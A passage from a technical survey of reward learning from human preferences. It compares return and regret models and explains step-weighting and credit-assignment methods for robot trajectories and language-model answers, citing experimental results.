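Most systems assume that people compare returns, yet they often work well even if that assumption is wrong. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation. The return and regret models both give each step a number, add up the numbers and apply the same curve to the difference between the two totals. If people's choices reflect regret, a learner that assumes returns therefore runs the same calculation, but the numbers it learns are optimal advantages rather than rewards.

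In the example with the goal, the true reward is −1 for every step. The learner would give 0 to each step towards the goal and −2 to each step away. This divides the reward incorrectly, but the result equals the true reward plus potential-based shaping, where the potential of each state is V\*. A step towards the goal raises V\* by 1, so its reward becomes −1 + 1 = 0. A step away lowers V\* by 1, so its reward becomes −1 − 1 = −2. Shaping of this kind does not change the optimal policy.

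The learned advantages make policy training easier, because the best action in each state is the one with the highest advantage. In simulated grid worlds, a standard learning algorithm needed less experience when trained on these advantages than on the true reward.

The mistake is harmless if the best action in every state has a value of exactly 0. No policy can then earn more than 0 in total, and only optimal actions achieve that total. But learned values contain errors and may include an arbitrary constant. Suppose the learner adds 1.1 to every value, so a step towards the goal earns 1.1 and a step away earns −0.9. Each trip back and forth then earns 0.2, and an agent that does not discount later rewards will repeat it forever instead of reaching the goal. If every loop loses points, the agent will instead try to end the episode, which is harmful in tasks that should continue.

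In 90 small grid worlds, Knox and colleagues compared two ways of using values learned from a simulated teacher whose choices reflected regret. One method picks the action with the highest learned value, and the other trains a policy to maximize the sum of the values. The results differed in only 75 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of those, the researchers could predict which method did better from whether the most rewarding loop gained or lost points.

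A partial solution is to include clips that continue after the episode has ended, with a known reward of 0 for each extra step. Comparing these clips with others helps determine the constant. In the experiments, this moved the highest value in each state closer to 0, but not all the way. Subtracting the highest value in each state would force that value to be 0, but would damage the result if people had compared returns.

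The same argument applies to chatbots. Developers usually treat a whole reply as one step and train the model to maximize that reply's score, ignoring later turns of the conversation. This is correct if the score is an advantage, because the person has already considered how the reply affects the rest of the conversation, but it is hard to justify if the score is a reward. The evidence that people judge this way comes from a task with a van on a grid, and nobody has shown that annotators who read a single reply think about later turns.

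### A few decisive moments

The return and regret models both sum a quantity over all steps, but people's memories of an experience seem to work differently. The *peak-end rule*, which *Decision-making with distorted memory* (2021) attributes to Daniel Kahneman and colleagues, predicts how people remember an experience from a weighted average of its most intense moment and its end. Studies of painful medical procedures and of satisfaction with material goods, among others, have found evidence for it. *PREFAB* (2026), which studies how people label their own emotions, cites research in which this bias strongly influenced labels given after an experience.

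Suppose one clip has step rewards of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 2, and another has 0, 0, 5, 0 and 3. The first has the higher return, 10 against 8. But if a person judges each clip by the average of its highest and final rewards, the first scores 2 and the second scores 4, so they choose the second. A learner trained as if the person had compared returns will then raise its reward estimates for all five steps in the second clip, including the three worth 0, and lower them for all five steps in the first, which are each worth 2.

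*Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) concludes from the psychological evidence that adding up rewards is an unrealistic model of how people rate an experience. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021) tries to reduce the problem by looping clips with no time limit, so people can review each part as often as they like. This seems sensible, although a moment can still stand out after repeated viewing.

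Most of the evidence for this bias comes from people judging their own experiences, so it is hard to know how much it affects comparisons of robot clips. A preference for good endings may also be reasonable, because the last state affects what can follow, and the regret model already includes this. Comparing complete attempts would be a cleaner test of the bias. If the attempts start in the same state and no chance is involved, comparing regret is the same as comparing returns, so a preference for good endings beyond what the returns explain would suggest the peak-end rule.

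Similar questions arise when a person takes over from a robot to correct it. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) considers two assumptions about the steps before the correction. Either the behaviour got steadily worse until the person stepped in, or it improved up to a peak and then got worse. Suppose an arm approaches a handle for three seconds, drifts past it for one second and is then corrected. Under the first assumption, the learner ranks each step of the approach below the one before, although the arm was doing well. Under the second, it can limit the blame to the last second, but it has to estimate where the peak was. Some algorithms learn a weight for each step instead of choosing a rule in advance.

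### Changing how people judge

Researchers can try to get people to judge the way the model assumes, instead of changing the model to fit people. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this with the delivery game. They steered some groups towards the return model or the regret model and compared them with control groups. In one experiment, they displayed each clip's return or regret next to it, which is possible only when the true reward is known. In another, they taught people to calculate one of these quantities. In a third, they taught people in the delivery game but tested them in a different game with a spaceship.

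The last approach changed only the question. The control group was asked "Which path do you prefer?", the return group "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and the regret group "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

| Method | Intended model | People in steered group | Did choices move towards it? | Learned reward compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display the quantity | Return | 39 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Better |
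| Display the quantity | Regret | 43 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Better |
| Training, same game | Return | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Worse |
| Training, same game | Regret | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Better |
| Training, new game | Return | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Better |
| Training, new game | Regret | 10 | No | Better |
| Different question | Return | 9 | Yes (p < 0.05) | Better |
| Different question | Regret | 9 | Slightly, not significant | Better |

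The last column shows how often the learned rewards led to near-optimal policies when the learner assumed the intended model. The researchers judged this from graphs rather than with a statistical test.

Training people to compare returns in the same game made their choices follow the return model more closely, but the learned rewards got worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the return model's identifiability problems. Even if people judge exactly as the learner assumes, their labels may not contain the information needed to find the right reward.

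Regret training did not carry over to the new game, possibly because calculating regret is tiring. Participants trained to calculate regret reported more trouble concentrating than those trained to calculate returns. There was also less room for improvement, since the control group's choices already fitted the regret model better than the return-trained group's choices fitted the return model.

A further test with 10 people per group added tunnels that moved the van to a random place. The question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make people judge by the return plus the change in the van's prospects, including luck. Instead, it shifted their judgments significantly towards the regret model, which ignores luck. The wording of the question therefore affects how people judge, but the effect is hard to predict.

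These results are preliminary because most groups had only 9 or 10 people. The significance tests also treated each comparison as a separate observation, although answers from the same person are likely to be similar, so the p-values are probably too small. The experimenters taught participants a reward function, and people with their own idea of a good result may be harder to steer.

### More labels under the wrong assumption

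With unlimited labels, a learner settles on the step rewards that best reproduce people's choices under the model it assumes. Sometimes the wrong model reproduces them perfectly. In the example with the goal, values of 0 for steps towards it and −2 for steps away exactly predict choices based on regret, even though the learner treats these values as rewards. Testing the values on new labels from the same task would not reveal the mistake.

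The mistake would appear if someone moved the goal to the opposite side. The true reward, −1 per step until the agent reaches the goal, would still be correct. But the learned values would penalize every step away from the old goal, so the agent would walk to where the goal used to be. Optimal advantages combine the reward with the best plan for one environment, and that plan may no longer be right when the environment changes.

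In other cases, no set of step rewards can reproduce the labels. Suppose one clip shows a slip followed by a good grasp, and another shows the same two steps in reverse order. Their returns are equal whatever rewards the two steps receive. If 90 per cent of people prefer the clip that ends well, a learner that gives each step a fixed reward will still predict 50 per cent. More labels would rule out chance as the cause of the gap, but the learner could close it only by changing its assumption about how people judge.

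## Can an algorithm infer which steps mattered in a trajectory?

A label for a whole clip doesn't determine how much each step contributed, so an algorithm that divides the label among steps has to add an assumption. In the earlier example, where states A and B are together worth 1, the basic method divides that value equally by default. Several newer methods use the same labels but base the division on a network's attention, a demonstration of the task, a memory of earlier steps or a short list of rules.

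### Learning weights and rewards together

*Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) drops the basic method's assumptions that a step's reward depends only on the current state and action and that every step counts equally towards the person's choice. In its model, the reward r_t can depend on everything in the clip up to step t, and each step has a weight w_t. The clip's score, the sum of w_t × r_t over all steps, replaces the return in the Bradley-Terry formula.

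A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, computes each step's reward and weight. Its attention mechanism measures how relevant each step is to every other step, and a step's weight is the average attention it receives. The weights are therefore positive and add up to 1. Unlike the reward, the weight depends on the whole clip, because a turn's importance may only become clear later. The network learns weights and rewards together from the labels.

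Weights can represent a judge who remembers only a few moments. In the earlier example of the peak-end rule, a person preferred a clip with step rewards of 0, 0, 5, 0 and 3 to a clip with five rewards of 2. If the weights for the first clip are 0.5 on the third and fifth steps and almost 0 elsewhere, its score is 4, while the second clip scores 2 with any weights. The model can therefore fit the choice without changing the true rewards. The agent then trains on the rewards without the weights, which makes sense if the weights describe the judge's memory and not the task.

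However, the labels cannot ensure that the network separates weight from reward in this way. Suppose A and B each have a reward of 1, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, so they contribute 0.9 and 0.1 to the score. Weights of 0.5 each and rewards of 1.8 and 0.2 give the same contributions and therefore the same predicted choice. But an agent would value A and B equally in the first case, and A nine times as much as B in the second. The weights therefore add another ambiguity, and the split the network learns depends on which patterns it learns most easily.

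Kim and colleagues tested the method with human labels they provided themselves. They used between 100 and 1,000 comparisons per dataset and trained policies offline. The table shows averages over four datasets per group. A score of 100 means expert performance for the first two groups, and the last row shows success rates in per cent.

| Tasks | Basic method | Reward with memory, equal weights | Preference Transformer | True reward |
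|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 | 58.8 |
| Hopping and walking robots | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 | 84.4 |
| Robot arm | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 | 78.6 |

The gain in the maze is large, and the basic method's poor results suggest that a good reward was necessary there. It is less clear that the weights caused the gain. The method in the second column also takes earlier steps into account, but it uses a different type of network, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the weights. Memory was clearly useful in another test, in which a hopping robot learned double backflips from 300 comparisons. The robot failed to learn them with a reward based only on the current state and action, which do not show how many rotations it has completed.

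To show that the weights identify important moments, Kim and colleagues plot them for two clips from the maze. The weights rise sharply when the robot turns towards the goal and when it flips over. Both moments plausibly matter, but the plots do not show whether the labellers based their decisions on them.

Later comparisons gave mixed results. Gao and colleagues tested eight robot-arm tasks and found that the basic method did better than Preference Transformer on seven with 100 labels and on six with 200. They suspect that the transformer's greater complexity caused this. Taranovic and colleagues used 500 labels on ten such tasks, and Preference Transformer did best among the existing methods, with an average success rate of 73.5 per cent.

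### Weights from a model that predicts the future

*Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (Verma and Metcalf, 2024) takes each step's weight from a *world model*, a separate network that predicts the next state from the states and actions so far. This network isn't trained on the labels. The method, Hindsight PRIOR, assumes that people pay attention to the steps that are most useful for this prediction. For example, a person watching a character jump to a rope would probably notice the takeoff, which might also help the model predict where the character lands.

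The method then uses *return redistribution*, which in ordinary reinforcement learning spreads a known, delayed reward over earlier steps to make policy training easier. Hindsight PRIOR instead spreads the return that the reward model currently predicts. It multiplies this return by each step's share of the world model's attention to get a target for that step's reward. If the predicted return is 6 and the attention shares are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the targets are 0.6, 1.2 and 4.2.

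If the reward model currently gives each step 2, its mean squared error from these targets is (1.96 + 0.64 + 4.84) / 3, which is 2.48. Training minimizes the usual cross-entropy loss plus a multiple of this error. Because the targets add up to the predicted return, the labels still determine which clip should have the higher total, and the attention weights determine how to divide each total among the steps. If A and B have weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and are together worth 1, their targets are 0.7 and 0.3.

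All labels in the experiments came from a simulated teacher that preferred the clip with the higher true return. Verma and Metcalf report that their method, Hindsight PRIOR, recovered 20 per cent more reward on six robot-arm tasks and 15 per cent more on three walking and running tasks. These figures measure how well the policies performed during training, relative to a policy trained on the true reward, and not how accurate the step rewards were. Hindsight PRIOR's average score was 0.66 on the robot-arm tasks, against 0.53 to 0.56 for the four competing methods, and 0.59 on the walking and running tasks, against 0.48 to 0.55.

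The reported gains match those calculated against the average of the four competing methods. Against the best of the four, the gains are about 18 and 7 per cent. Another method scored slightly higher than Hindsight PRIOR on two of the three walking and running tasks, so Hindsight PRIOR's overall lead on these tasks came mostly from the one with a running robot.

Verma and Metcalf also changed parts of the method to find out where the gains came from:

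- Giving every step in a clip the same target did about as well as PEBBLE, the algorithm on which Hindsight PRIOR builds, and sometimes slightly better. Redistribution alone therefore explains little of the gain.
- Teaching the reward model how states follow one another, without redistributing the return, helped somewhat but less than the full method.
- Exaggerating the differences between the attention weights made no noticeable difference.
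- Making the redistribution error so important that the labels hardly counted left the agent unable to learn anything.

The last result is unsurprising, because the redistribution error does not depend on which clip people prefer. Giving every step a reward of 0 makes this error 0, since a return of 0 produces targets of 0.

The other tests are decent evidence that the attention weights contain useful information about these tasks. The method also tolerated wrong labels well on a window-opening task, where it did better with 20 per cent of labels wrong than PEBBLE did with none wrong.

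The way it uses the weights is harder to defend. Attention weights are never negative, so all the targets in a clip have the same sign as its return. Suppose the true rewards are 5, 4 and −3, because the arm approaches a cup, grasps it and then knocks it over. The return is 6. Knocking over the cup affects everything that follows, so it might well get the weight of 0.7 from the example. Its target would be 4.2, the highest in the clip, even though it was a mistake. Other clips in which the cup falls may lower its reward again, but the redistribution works against this whenever the rest of the clip is good enough to keep the return positive.

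The targets also depend on the constant added to every step's reward, which comparisons of equally long clips cannot determine. If the learner subtracts 3 from every step's reward, the return of 6 becomes −3. The targets are then −0.3, −0.6 and −2.1, so the step with the most attention gets the lowest reward instead of the highest. So even if attention correctly identifies the important step, it does not show whether that step was good or bad.

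### Weights from a demonstration

Gao and colleagues, whose evidence on flat rewards appeared earlier, assume that the important steps are the ones that resemble an expert's. Their method, search-based preference weighting, needs at least one demonstration of the task. For each step in a labelled clip, it finds the most similar state and action in the demonstration and measures the distance d_t between them. The step's weight is

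w_t = exp(−d_t / τ) / Σ exp(−d_j / τ),

where the sum covers all steps in the clip. A small τ concentrates the weight on the most expert-like steps, and a large one makes the weights nearly equal. As in Preference Transformer, the clip's score is the weighted sum of its step rewards, but here the weights are fixed before the reward model starts to learn.

This changes how much a label affects each step's reward. If A has a weight of 0.9 and B has 0.1, every update changes A's reward nine times as much as B's. If both rewards start at 0, training would end with about 1.10 for A and 0.12 for B, since 0.9 × 1.10 + 0.1 × 0.12 is about 1. Many other values would also fit the labels, so the demonstration replaces the equal division with a different default.

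The main experiments used one demonstration and 100 or 200 simulated labels. The table shows success rates in per cent, averaged over five runs, with the 100-label result before the slash and the 200-label result after it. LiRE (Listwise Reward Estimation) combines comparisons into ranked lists of clips and makes no assumption about which steps matter.

| Task | Basic method | Preference Transformer | LiRE | Search-based weighting |
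|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unplug a peg | 33 / 28 | 32 / 32 | 35 / 40 | 45 / 63 |
| Close a box | 2 / 2 | 1 / 1 | 17 / 26 | 47 / 41 |
| Sweep | 40 / 23 | 0 / 0 | 46 / 28 | 50 / 75 |
| Sweep into a hole | 32 / 25 | 46 / 54 | 55 / 56 | 58 / 64 |
| Pull a handle | 30 / 27 | 22 / 25 | 61 / 65 | 53 / 59 |
| Turn a dial | 34 / 44 | 26 / 43 | 45 / 50 | 46 / 48 |
| Open a drawer | 92 / 95 | 72 / 83 | 80 / 90 | 99 / 100 |
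| Pull a lever | 98 / 95 | 76 / 73 | 95 / 93 | 98 / 98 |

Search-based weighting did best or nearly best on most tasks, but LiRE did best at pulling the handle with either number of labels, and narrowly best at turning the dial with 200 labels. Many of the smaller differences could be due to chance, since the standard deviations were often above 10 points.

The other methods in the table had no demonstration, so the extra information may explain part of the advantage. But the demonstration was not enough without labels. A policy that only copied it closed the box in 18 per cent of attempts and turned the dial in 13 per cent. Rewarding the agent for staying close to the demonstration also failed on most tasks. With 200 labels, τ = 0.7 gave the best results of the five values tested, and equal weights did clearly worse.

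Another test used the same weights but redistributed the return as in Hindsight PRIOR. With 200 labels, this variant succeeded in 37 per cent of attempts at sweeping, 33 per cent at pulling the handle and 38 per cent at turning the dial. It did worse than search-based weighting on all three tasks, and worse than even the basic method on the dial. The quality of the learned reward therefore depends on how a method uses the weights as well as on how good they are. Gao and colleagues think that the redistribution error conflicts with the loss for the labels.

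Experienced annotators also labelled clips for two of the tasks. With 200 of these labels, search-based weighting succeeded in 56 per cent of attempts at closing the box and 70 per cent at sweeping into the hole, compared with 19 and 39 per cent for Preference Transformer. This is encouraging, but the test covered only two tasks and did not include the basic method or LiRE.

The assumption's main weakness is that decisive mistakes rarely resemble anything an expert does. Suppose three steps have distances of 0.1, 0.5 and 2 from the demonstration, and the arm knocks over the cup in the third. With τ = 0.7, their weights are 0.61, 0.35 and 0.04. If a person rejects the clip because of the cup, training lowers the first step's reward 15 times as strongly as the mistake's. Other clips may raise the first step's reward again, but the mistake gets little weight in any of them, so its reward depends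 mostly on how the network generalizes from other steps. A good solution that differs from the demonstration would also get too little weight.

### Treating a trajectory as a labelled bag

No fixed step rewards can explain the last example in the previous section, in which people prefer a slip followed by a good grasp to the same two steps in reverse order. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, by Joseph Early, Tom Bewley and colleagues, addresses such cases with a reward that depends on a memory of earlier steps.

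*Multiple-instance learning* is an approach to problems where a bag of items has a label but the individual items don't. For example, someone may know that a bunch of keys opens a door without knowing which key does. Here, the trajectory is the bag and its steps are the items. A recurrent network reads the steps in order and updates a small memory after each one. It predicts a reward for each step from the memory and that step, and these rewards must add up to the trajectory's label. This approach also assumes that the relevant part of the past fits into the small memory, which held only two numbers in the experiments.

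The labels were exact returns from a simulated teacher, so they contained more information than categorical labels would. In one of the five tasks, a treasure gave no reward until the agent had collected a key. The state included only the agent's position, not whether it had the key, so a model without memory predicted returns badly.

Early and colleagues measured errors in the returns and in the step rewards separately. On the key task, the model with the lowest error in the returns was one that produced a single prediction for the whole trajectory. To get step rewards from it, the experimenters fed it longer and longer parts of the trajectory and calculated how much the prediction changed at each step. The table shows the mean squared errors:

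| Model | Error in returns | Error in step rewards |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 7.764 | 0.011 |
| Memory, one prediction per trajectory | 0.360 | 0.010 |
| Memory, one reward per step | 0.488 | 0.002 |
| Memory and direct access to the current step, one reward per step | 0.391 | 0.001 |

The model that predicted returns best was about as bad at dividing them among steps as the model without memory. This is probably because its training never involved step rewards, so nothing kept its predictions for unfinished trajectories accurate. The result is unusually direct evidence that a method can predict whole-trajectory labels well and still assign credit poorly.

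Agents trained on rewards from the last model in the table performed best overall. On two tasks, they outperformed agents with access to the true reward and the missing information, possibly because the learned reward was easier to train on. On nearly every measure, the model also did better with fewer than 30 per cent of its labels swapped than the model without memory did with correct labels.

Giving a reward function memory makes it more flexible, which can make the division of reward among steps more ambiguous. For example, if every agent that collects a key goes on to reach a treasure, the model can assign the reward to either step. Only trajectories in which an agent collects the key but misses the treasure would distinguish the two.

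### Restricting the reward to a few rules

The opposite approach is to allow fewer reward functions. *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) builds on a method by Tom Bewley and Freddy Lecue that represents the reward as a decision tree. The tree sorts steps into groups, called leaves, using a series of tests, such as whether an aircraft is below a certain altitude. Every step in a leaf receives the same reward. A tree with 20 leaves has only 20 different rewards, so a few hundred comparisons can test it thoroughly.

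The learner uses the Bradley-Terry model to estimate a return for each trajectory. It then divides each return equally among the trajectory's steps, and sets the reward of a leaf to the average share of the steps in it. For example, if two ten-step trajectories have estimated returns of 10 and 2, each step gets a share of 1 in the first and 0.2 in the second. If eight steps of the first trajectory and two of the second are near a target, the reward for being near it is (8 × 1 + 2 × 0.2) / 10, or 0.84. The reward for being far away is (2 × 1 + 8 × 0.2) / 10, or 0.36.

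These rewards rank the trajectories correctly, but they imply returns of 7.4 and 4.6 instead of 10 and 2. Rewards of about 1.27 and −0.07 would match the returns exactly. The simple average therefore understates the difference between the leaves, although Bewley and Lecue found it more robust than several more sophisticated rules.

To build the tree, the learner repeatedly adds the question that most reduces the number of wrongly predicted comparisons, and then removes questions that contribute little. The choice of questions settles any remaining ambiguity. For instance, if a tree puts A and B in the same leaf, they must have the same reward.

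Bewley and colleagues tested the method on three simulated flying tasks with 1,000 comparisons from a simulated teacher. They measured how much return a policy lost compared with one that used the true reward, as a fraction of the loss from acting at random. The median loss was 12, 4 and 5 per cent on the three tasks with trees, and between −3 and 1 per cent with neural networks. Trees performed slightly worse, but people can check a tree's rewards directly.

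The best tree for a task in which one aircraft follows another had 17 leaves. Its step rewards had a 0.90 correlation with the true ones, and it correctly penalized flying below an altitude of 50. But it missed the ideal distance of 20 between the aircraft, because none of its splits used a distance below 43.

One of its leaves was also obviously wrong, giving a high reward for being far from the other aircraft. The researchers traced this error to a single step in one of the best trajectories. That step was the only one in the leaf, so the leaf received that trajectory's average reward. The same kind of error could go unnoticed in a neural network, where nobody can look up which steps a reward came from.

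### Newer methods that avoid the division

Some recent methods are meant to avoid inferring step rewards from whole-clip labels. PAWS (Taranovic et al., 2026) weights all actions in a segment equally during policy training, which assumes they are of similar quality.

In one experiment, they trained a network on comparisons of 64-step segments, then had a learner use its scores for shorter pieces. The success rate fell from 78 per cent with whole segments to 76 per cent with 32-step pieces, 70 per cent with 16-step pieces and 64 per cent with 8-step pieces. The network's scores for short pieces were therefore less useful than its scores for whole segments.

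Taranovic and colleagues also collected 50 comparisons per task from each of ten people. On a door-opening task, the two versions of PAWS succeeded in 82 and 86 per cent of attempts, compared with 77 per cent for Preference Transformer. On a button-pressing task, the methods performed too similarly to rank.

*Robometer* (2026) trains a reward model for robots on which of two videos is better, how far the task has progressed, and whether it succeeded. The progress targets provide information about individual moments, so the model doesn't have to infer all of it from the comparisons. The model also looks at both videos together when it predicts which is better, instead of scoring them separately and applying the Bradley-Terry formula. On unfamiliar data, this raised its score for ranking trajectories from 0.325 to 0.655.

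### What simulated labels can test

Apart from Preference Transformer, the methods that divide credit within a trajectory got most or all of their labels from simulated teachers. A teacher that adds up the true rewards weights every step equally, so its labels contain no human emphasis for a method to recover. If attention weights improve results in such a test, they must help the learner estimate the true reward or make training easier in some other way. That improvement is useful, but it does not show that the weights match what people notice.

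Preference Transformer also did well with labels from a simulated teacher, although it weights steps unequally and the teacher did not. Kim and colleagues expect that the model's use of earlier steps made its reward easier to learn from.

They also compared their own labels with those of the simulated teacher and found frequent disagreement on all tasks. In the maze, for example, a person could consider the robot's heading, but the simulated teacher did not account for it. On some of the easier tasks, the competing methods did better with simulated labels than with human ones. Results with a simulated teacher may therefore overstate how well a method would work with people.

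A more direct test would be to ask people which moments decided their choice and compare their answers with the weights. Verma and Metcalf leave this to future work and note that different people may consider different states important. Kim and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which video game players took longer to react, and moved their eyes more, in states that could lead to a large reward or penalty. Similar recordings of people comparing robot clips could show whether a method's weights correspond to what they looked at.

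## How is one verdict on a language model's answer spread over its parts?

The robot methods in the previous section mostly learn a reward for each step, but reward models for language models usually give a single score to the whole answer. Developers train these reward models on people's choices between two complete answers to the same prompt, using the Bradley-Terry formula to compare the two scores instead of sums of step rewards.

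During policy training, the last token receives the whole score and the others receive none of it. *RED* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks whether Walt Disney was the original creator of Mickey Mouse. The model says yes in a full sentence, and the reward model scores the answer at 0.8. The whole 0.8 goes to the invisible token that ends the answer, although the first word, "Yes", matters most. Each token usually also receives a penalty if the policy has drifted from the reference model, the model it started as, but this penalty doesn't show which tokens earned the score.

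The training algorithm has to estimate how much each token contributed to the final score. The most common algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict that score from an unfinished answer, and credits a token if the prediction rises after it. Because an answer can have hundreds of tokens but only one score, these predictions can be poor for a long time.

Several methods divide an answer's score more finely without asking people for more labels. This changes the rewards the policy trains on, so it could also change which policy is best. Without discounting, the best policy stays the same if each answer's token rewards add up to its original score, or to that score plus a constant shared by all answers to the same prompt.

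### Dividing the score by attention

*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses the reward model's attention to divide the score among the answer's tokens. The reward model's last layer gives each token an attention weight when it computes the score. The method rescales these weights to sum to 1, then multiplies each by the final score. If the final score is 0.8 and "Yes" has a rescaled weight of 0.4, "Yes" receives 0.32.

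Hindsight PRIOR used attention to change what the reward model learned about robots. Here the reward model is already trained, so dividing its reward among the parts of an answer affects only policy training.

The token rewards add up to the original score, which is enough to show that the best policy stays the same. Chan and colleagues instead prove this by describing their method as potential shaping, but that proof is shaky because their potential for an unfinished answer depends on how the policy will finish it.

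They compared this method with the usual single reward at the end and with an equal share for every token. The table shows the average reward during training:

| Task | Source of the score | All at the end | Equal shares | Shares by attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | Sentiment classifier | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | Human choices | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
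| Replies to single questions | Human choices | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

Attention helped most on the film reviews, where the score did not come from human preferences. On the summaries, the difference was within the margin of error. On the replies, equal shares accounted for most of the gain, although they contain no information about which tokens mattered. Equal shares also kept training stable when the experimenters forced the model to write long reviews, while training with a single reward at the end often failed. Much of the benefit may therefore come from giving the policy frequent rewards, regardless of their accuracy.

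An automated judge preferred replies from the attention method to those from ordinary training 69 per cent of the time, but Chan and colleagues report no such comparison with equal shares. They acknowledge that the attention method gives every token a reward with the same sign as the final score, so it also rewards a false sentence in a good answer. Hindsight PRIOR has the same weakness.

### Scoring unfinished answers

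Li and colleagues' method, RED, can give tokens in the same answer credits with different signs. It runs the reward model on every prefix of the answer (the text up to a given token) and credits each token with the change in score:

credit of token t = R(prompt, tokens up to t) − R(prompt, tokens up to t − 1).

Suppose the prompt alone scores 0, and the prefixes of a three-token answer score 0.5, −0.5 and 1.0. Each token's credit is the change in score when it is added, so the credits are 0.5, −1.0 and 1.5, which add up to the final score of 1.0. In general, the credits add up to the final score minus the prompt's score. The prompt's score is the same for every answer, so subtracting it does not change the best policy. This is a case of potential shaping, with the score of each prefix as its potential.

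However, the reward model learned from complete answers, so no label determined what an unfinished one should score. An answer that stops mid-sentence may score badly just because it is incomplete, and the words that finish the sentence would then get credit for completing it. In the earlier test with a key and a treasure, the same calculation gave poor step rewards even though the network predicted whole returns very well.

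Li and colleagues compared RED with ordinary PPO and with attention-based credit. The table shows the reward model's average score for each trained policy's answers. Nectar is a collection of questions with ranked answers, and LLaMA and LLaMA3 are the starting language models.

| Task and model | Before PPO | All at the end | Attention | RED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nectar, LLaMA | −1.85 | 1.46 | −0.43 | 3.48 |
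| Nectar, LLaMA3 | 2.51 | 3.97 | 2.48 | 5.63 |
| Reddit summaries, LLaMA | −0.05 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Reddit summaries, LLaMA3 | −0.10 | 1.88 | 1.68 | 1.99 |

Attention-based credit did worse than ordinary PPO in all four cases, which contradicts Chan and colleagues' results. Li and colleagues suspect that attention weights do not reflect which parts of an answer determine the reward model's score. They were testing a rival to their own method, so the comparison is not neutral, but it shows that the benefit of attention-based credit depends on the task or the training settings. All three methods have the same best policy in theory, so the differences must come from how close training came to it.

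The higher scores did not always mean better answers. On Nectar with LLaMA, GPT-4 preferred RED's answers to those of the starting model 59.5 per cent of the time, compared with 33.5 per cent for ordinary PPO. On the summaries with LLaMA3, the figures were 78.5 per cent for RED and 79 per cent for ordinary PPO.

A further test raises doubts about whether accurate credit caused the improvement. Li and colleagues added random noise to each token's credit, as large as the normal variation between credits in an answer, and adjusted the last token's credit to keep the total the same. Policies trained on the noisy credits still did better than those trained with a single reward at the end. Li and colleagues present this as a strength, since a rough division is good enough. But it also means that a better policy is weak evidence that the credits are accurate.

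### Credit from a preference-trained policy

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the policy on people's choices without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the reference model. *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) writes the reward that this implies for an answer y to a prompt x as a sum over tokens:

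r(x, y) = Σ β ln [π(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t)].

Here π is the trained policy, π_ref is the reference model, y_<t denotes the tokens before y_t, and β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from π_ref. Each term can serve as a token's credit, which is positive if training made the token more likely in that position and negative if training made it less likely.

Suppose β is 1 and the reference model starts its answer to the Disney question with "Yes" or "No" equally often. An answer is worth 1 if it starts with "Yes" and 0 if it starts with "No", whatever follows. The best policy then starts with "Yes" with probability 0.73. The credit for "Yes" is ln(0.73 / 0.5), or 0.38, and the credit for "No" is ln(0.27 / 0.5), or −0.62. These differ by 1, just as the values of the answers do. All later tokens get 0, so the first word gets all the credit even though the labels were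 for complete answers.

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, show why this works in general. For the best policy,

β ln [π\*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)] = r(s, a) + V\*(s′) − V\*(s),

where s is the text so far, a is the next token and s′ is the text after it. V\*(s) is the highest expected reward from s onwards, after subtracting the penalty for drifting. The credit is thus the token's true reward plus potential shaping, and the best policy stays the same. If the only reward comes at the end, the credit for every earlier token is simply the change in V\*. RED also credits changes in a prefix's score, but it relies on the reward model's untested scores for unfinished answers.

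The probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to 1, so DPO cannot move credit freely from one token to another. With enough comparisons, including ones between answers that begin the same way and then diverge, the labels would determine how credit is divided among the tokens. But real datasets usually contain only a few answers to each prompt, and, as with robot clips, a single comparison pushes the log-ratio of every token in an answer equally hard. In practice, the division therefore depends on how the network generalizes.

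Rafailov and colleagues give only examples as evidence. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on human choices between summaries of Reddit posts. In one post, a job applicant asked for $38,000 to $45,000 and was offered $38,000 for an entry-level job. The researchers changed a correct summary of the post to mention a $250,000 offer and a management position. The credits singled out both errors and hardly changed for the other tokens. This is encouraging, but we can't tell from a few hand-picked examples how often the method works, and the reference model alone might have given such an unusual salary a low probability.

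The average credit over tokens drawn from the reference model is always zero or less (−0.12 for the first word in the Disney example), so a slightly negative credit does not mean that a token is bad. Credits can also shift during training. *Se-DPO* (2026), which learns token credits as part of DPO, found that the fifth of tokens with the most learned credit early in training overlapped by only 34 per cent with the top fifth at the end.

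### Rewards for phrases

Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, argue that tokens are too small to judge individually. A token may be a fragment such as "cod" or "redd", whose contribution depends on what follows. Their reward model therefore gives a reward to each phrase instead.

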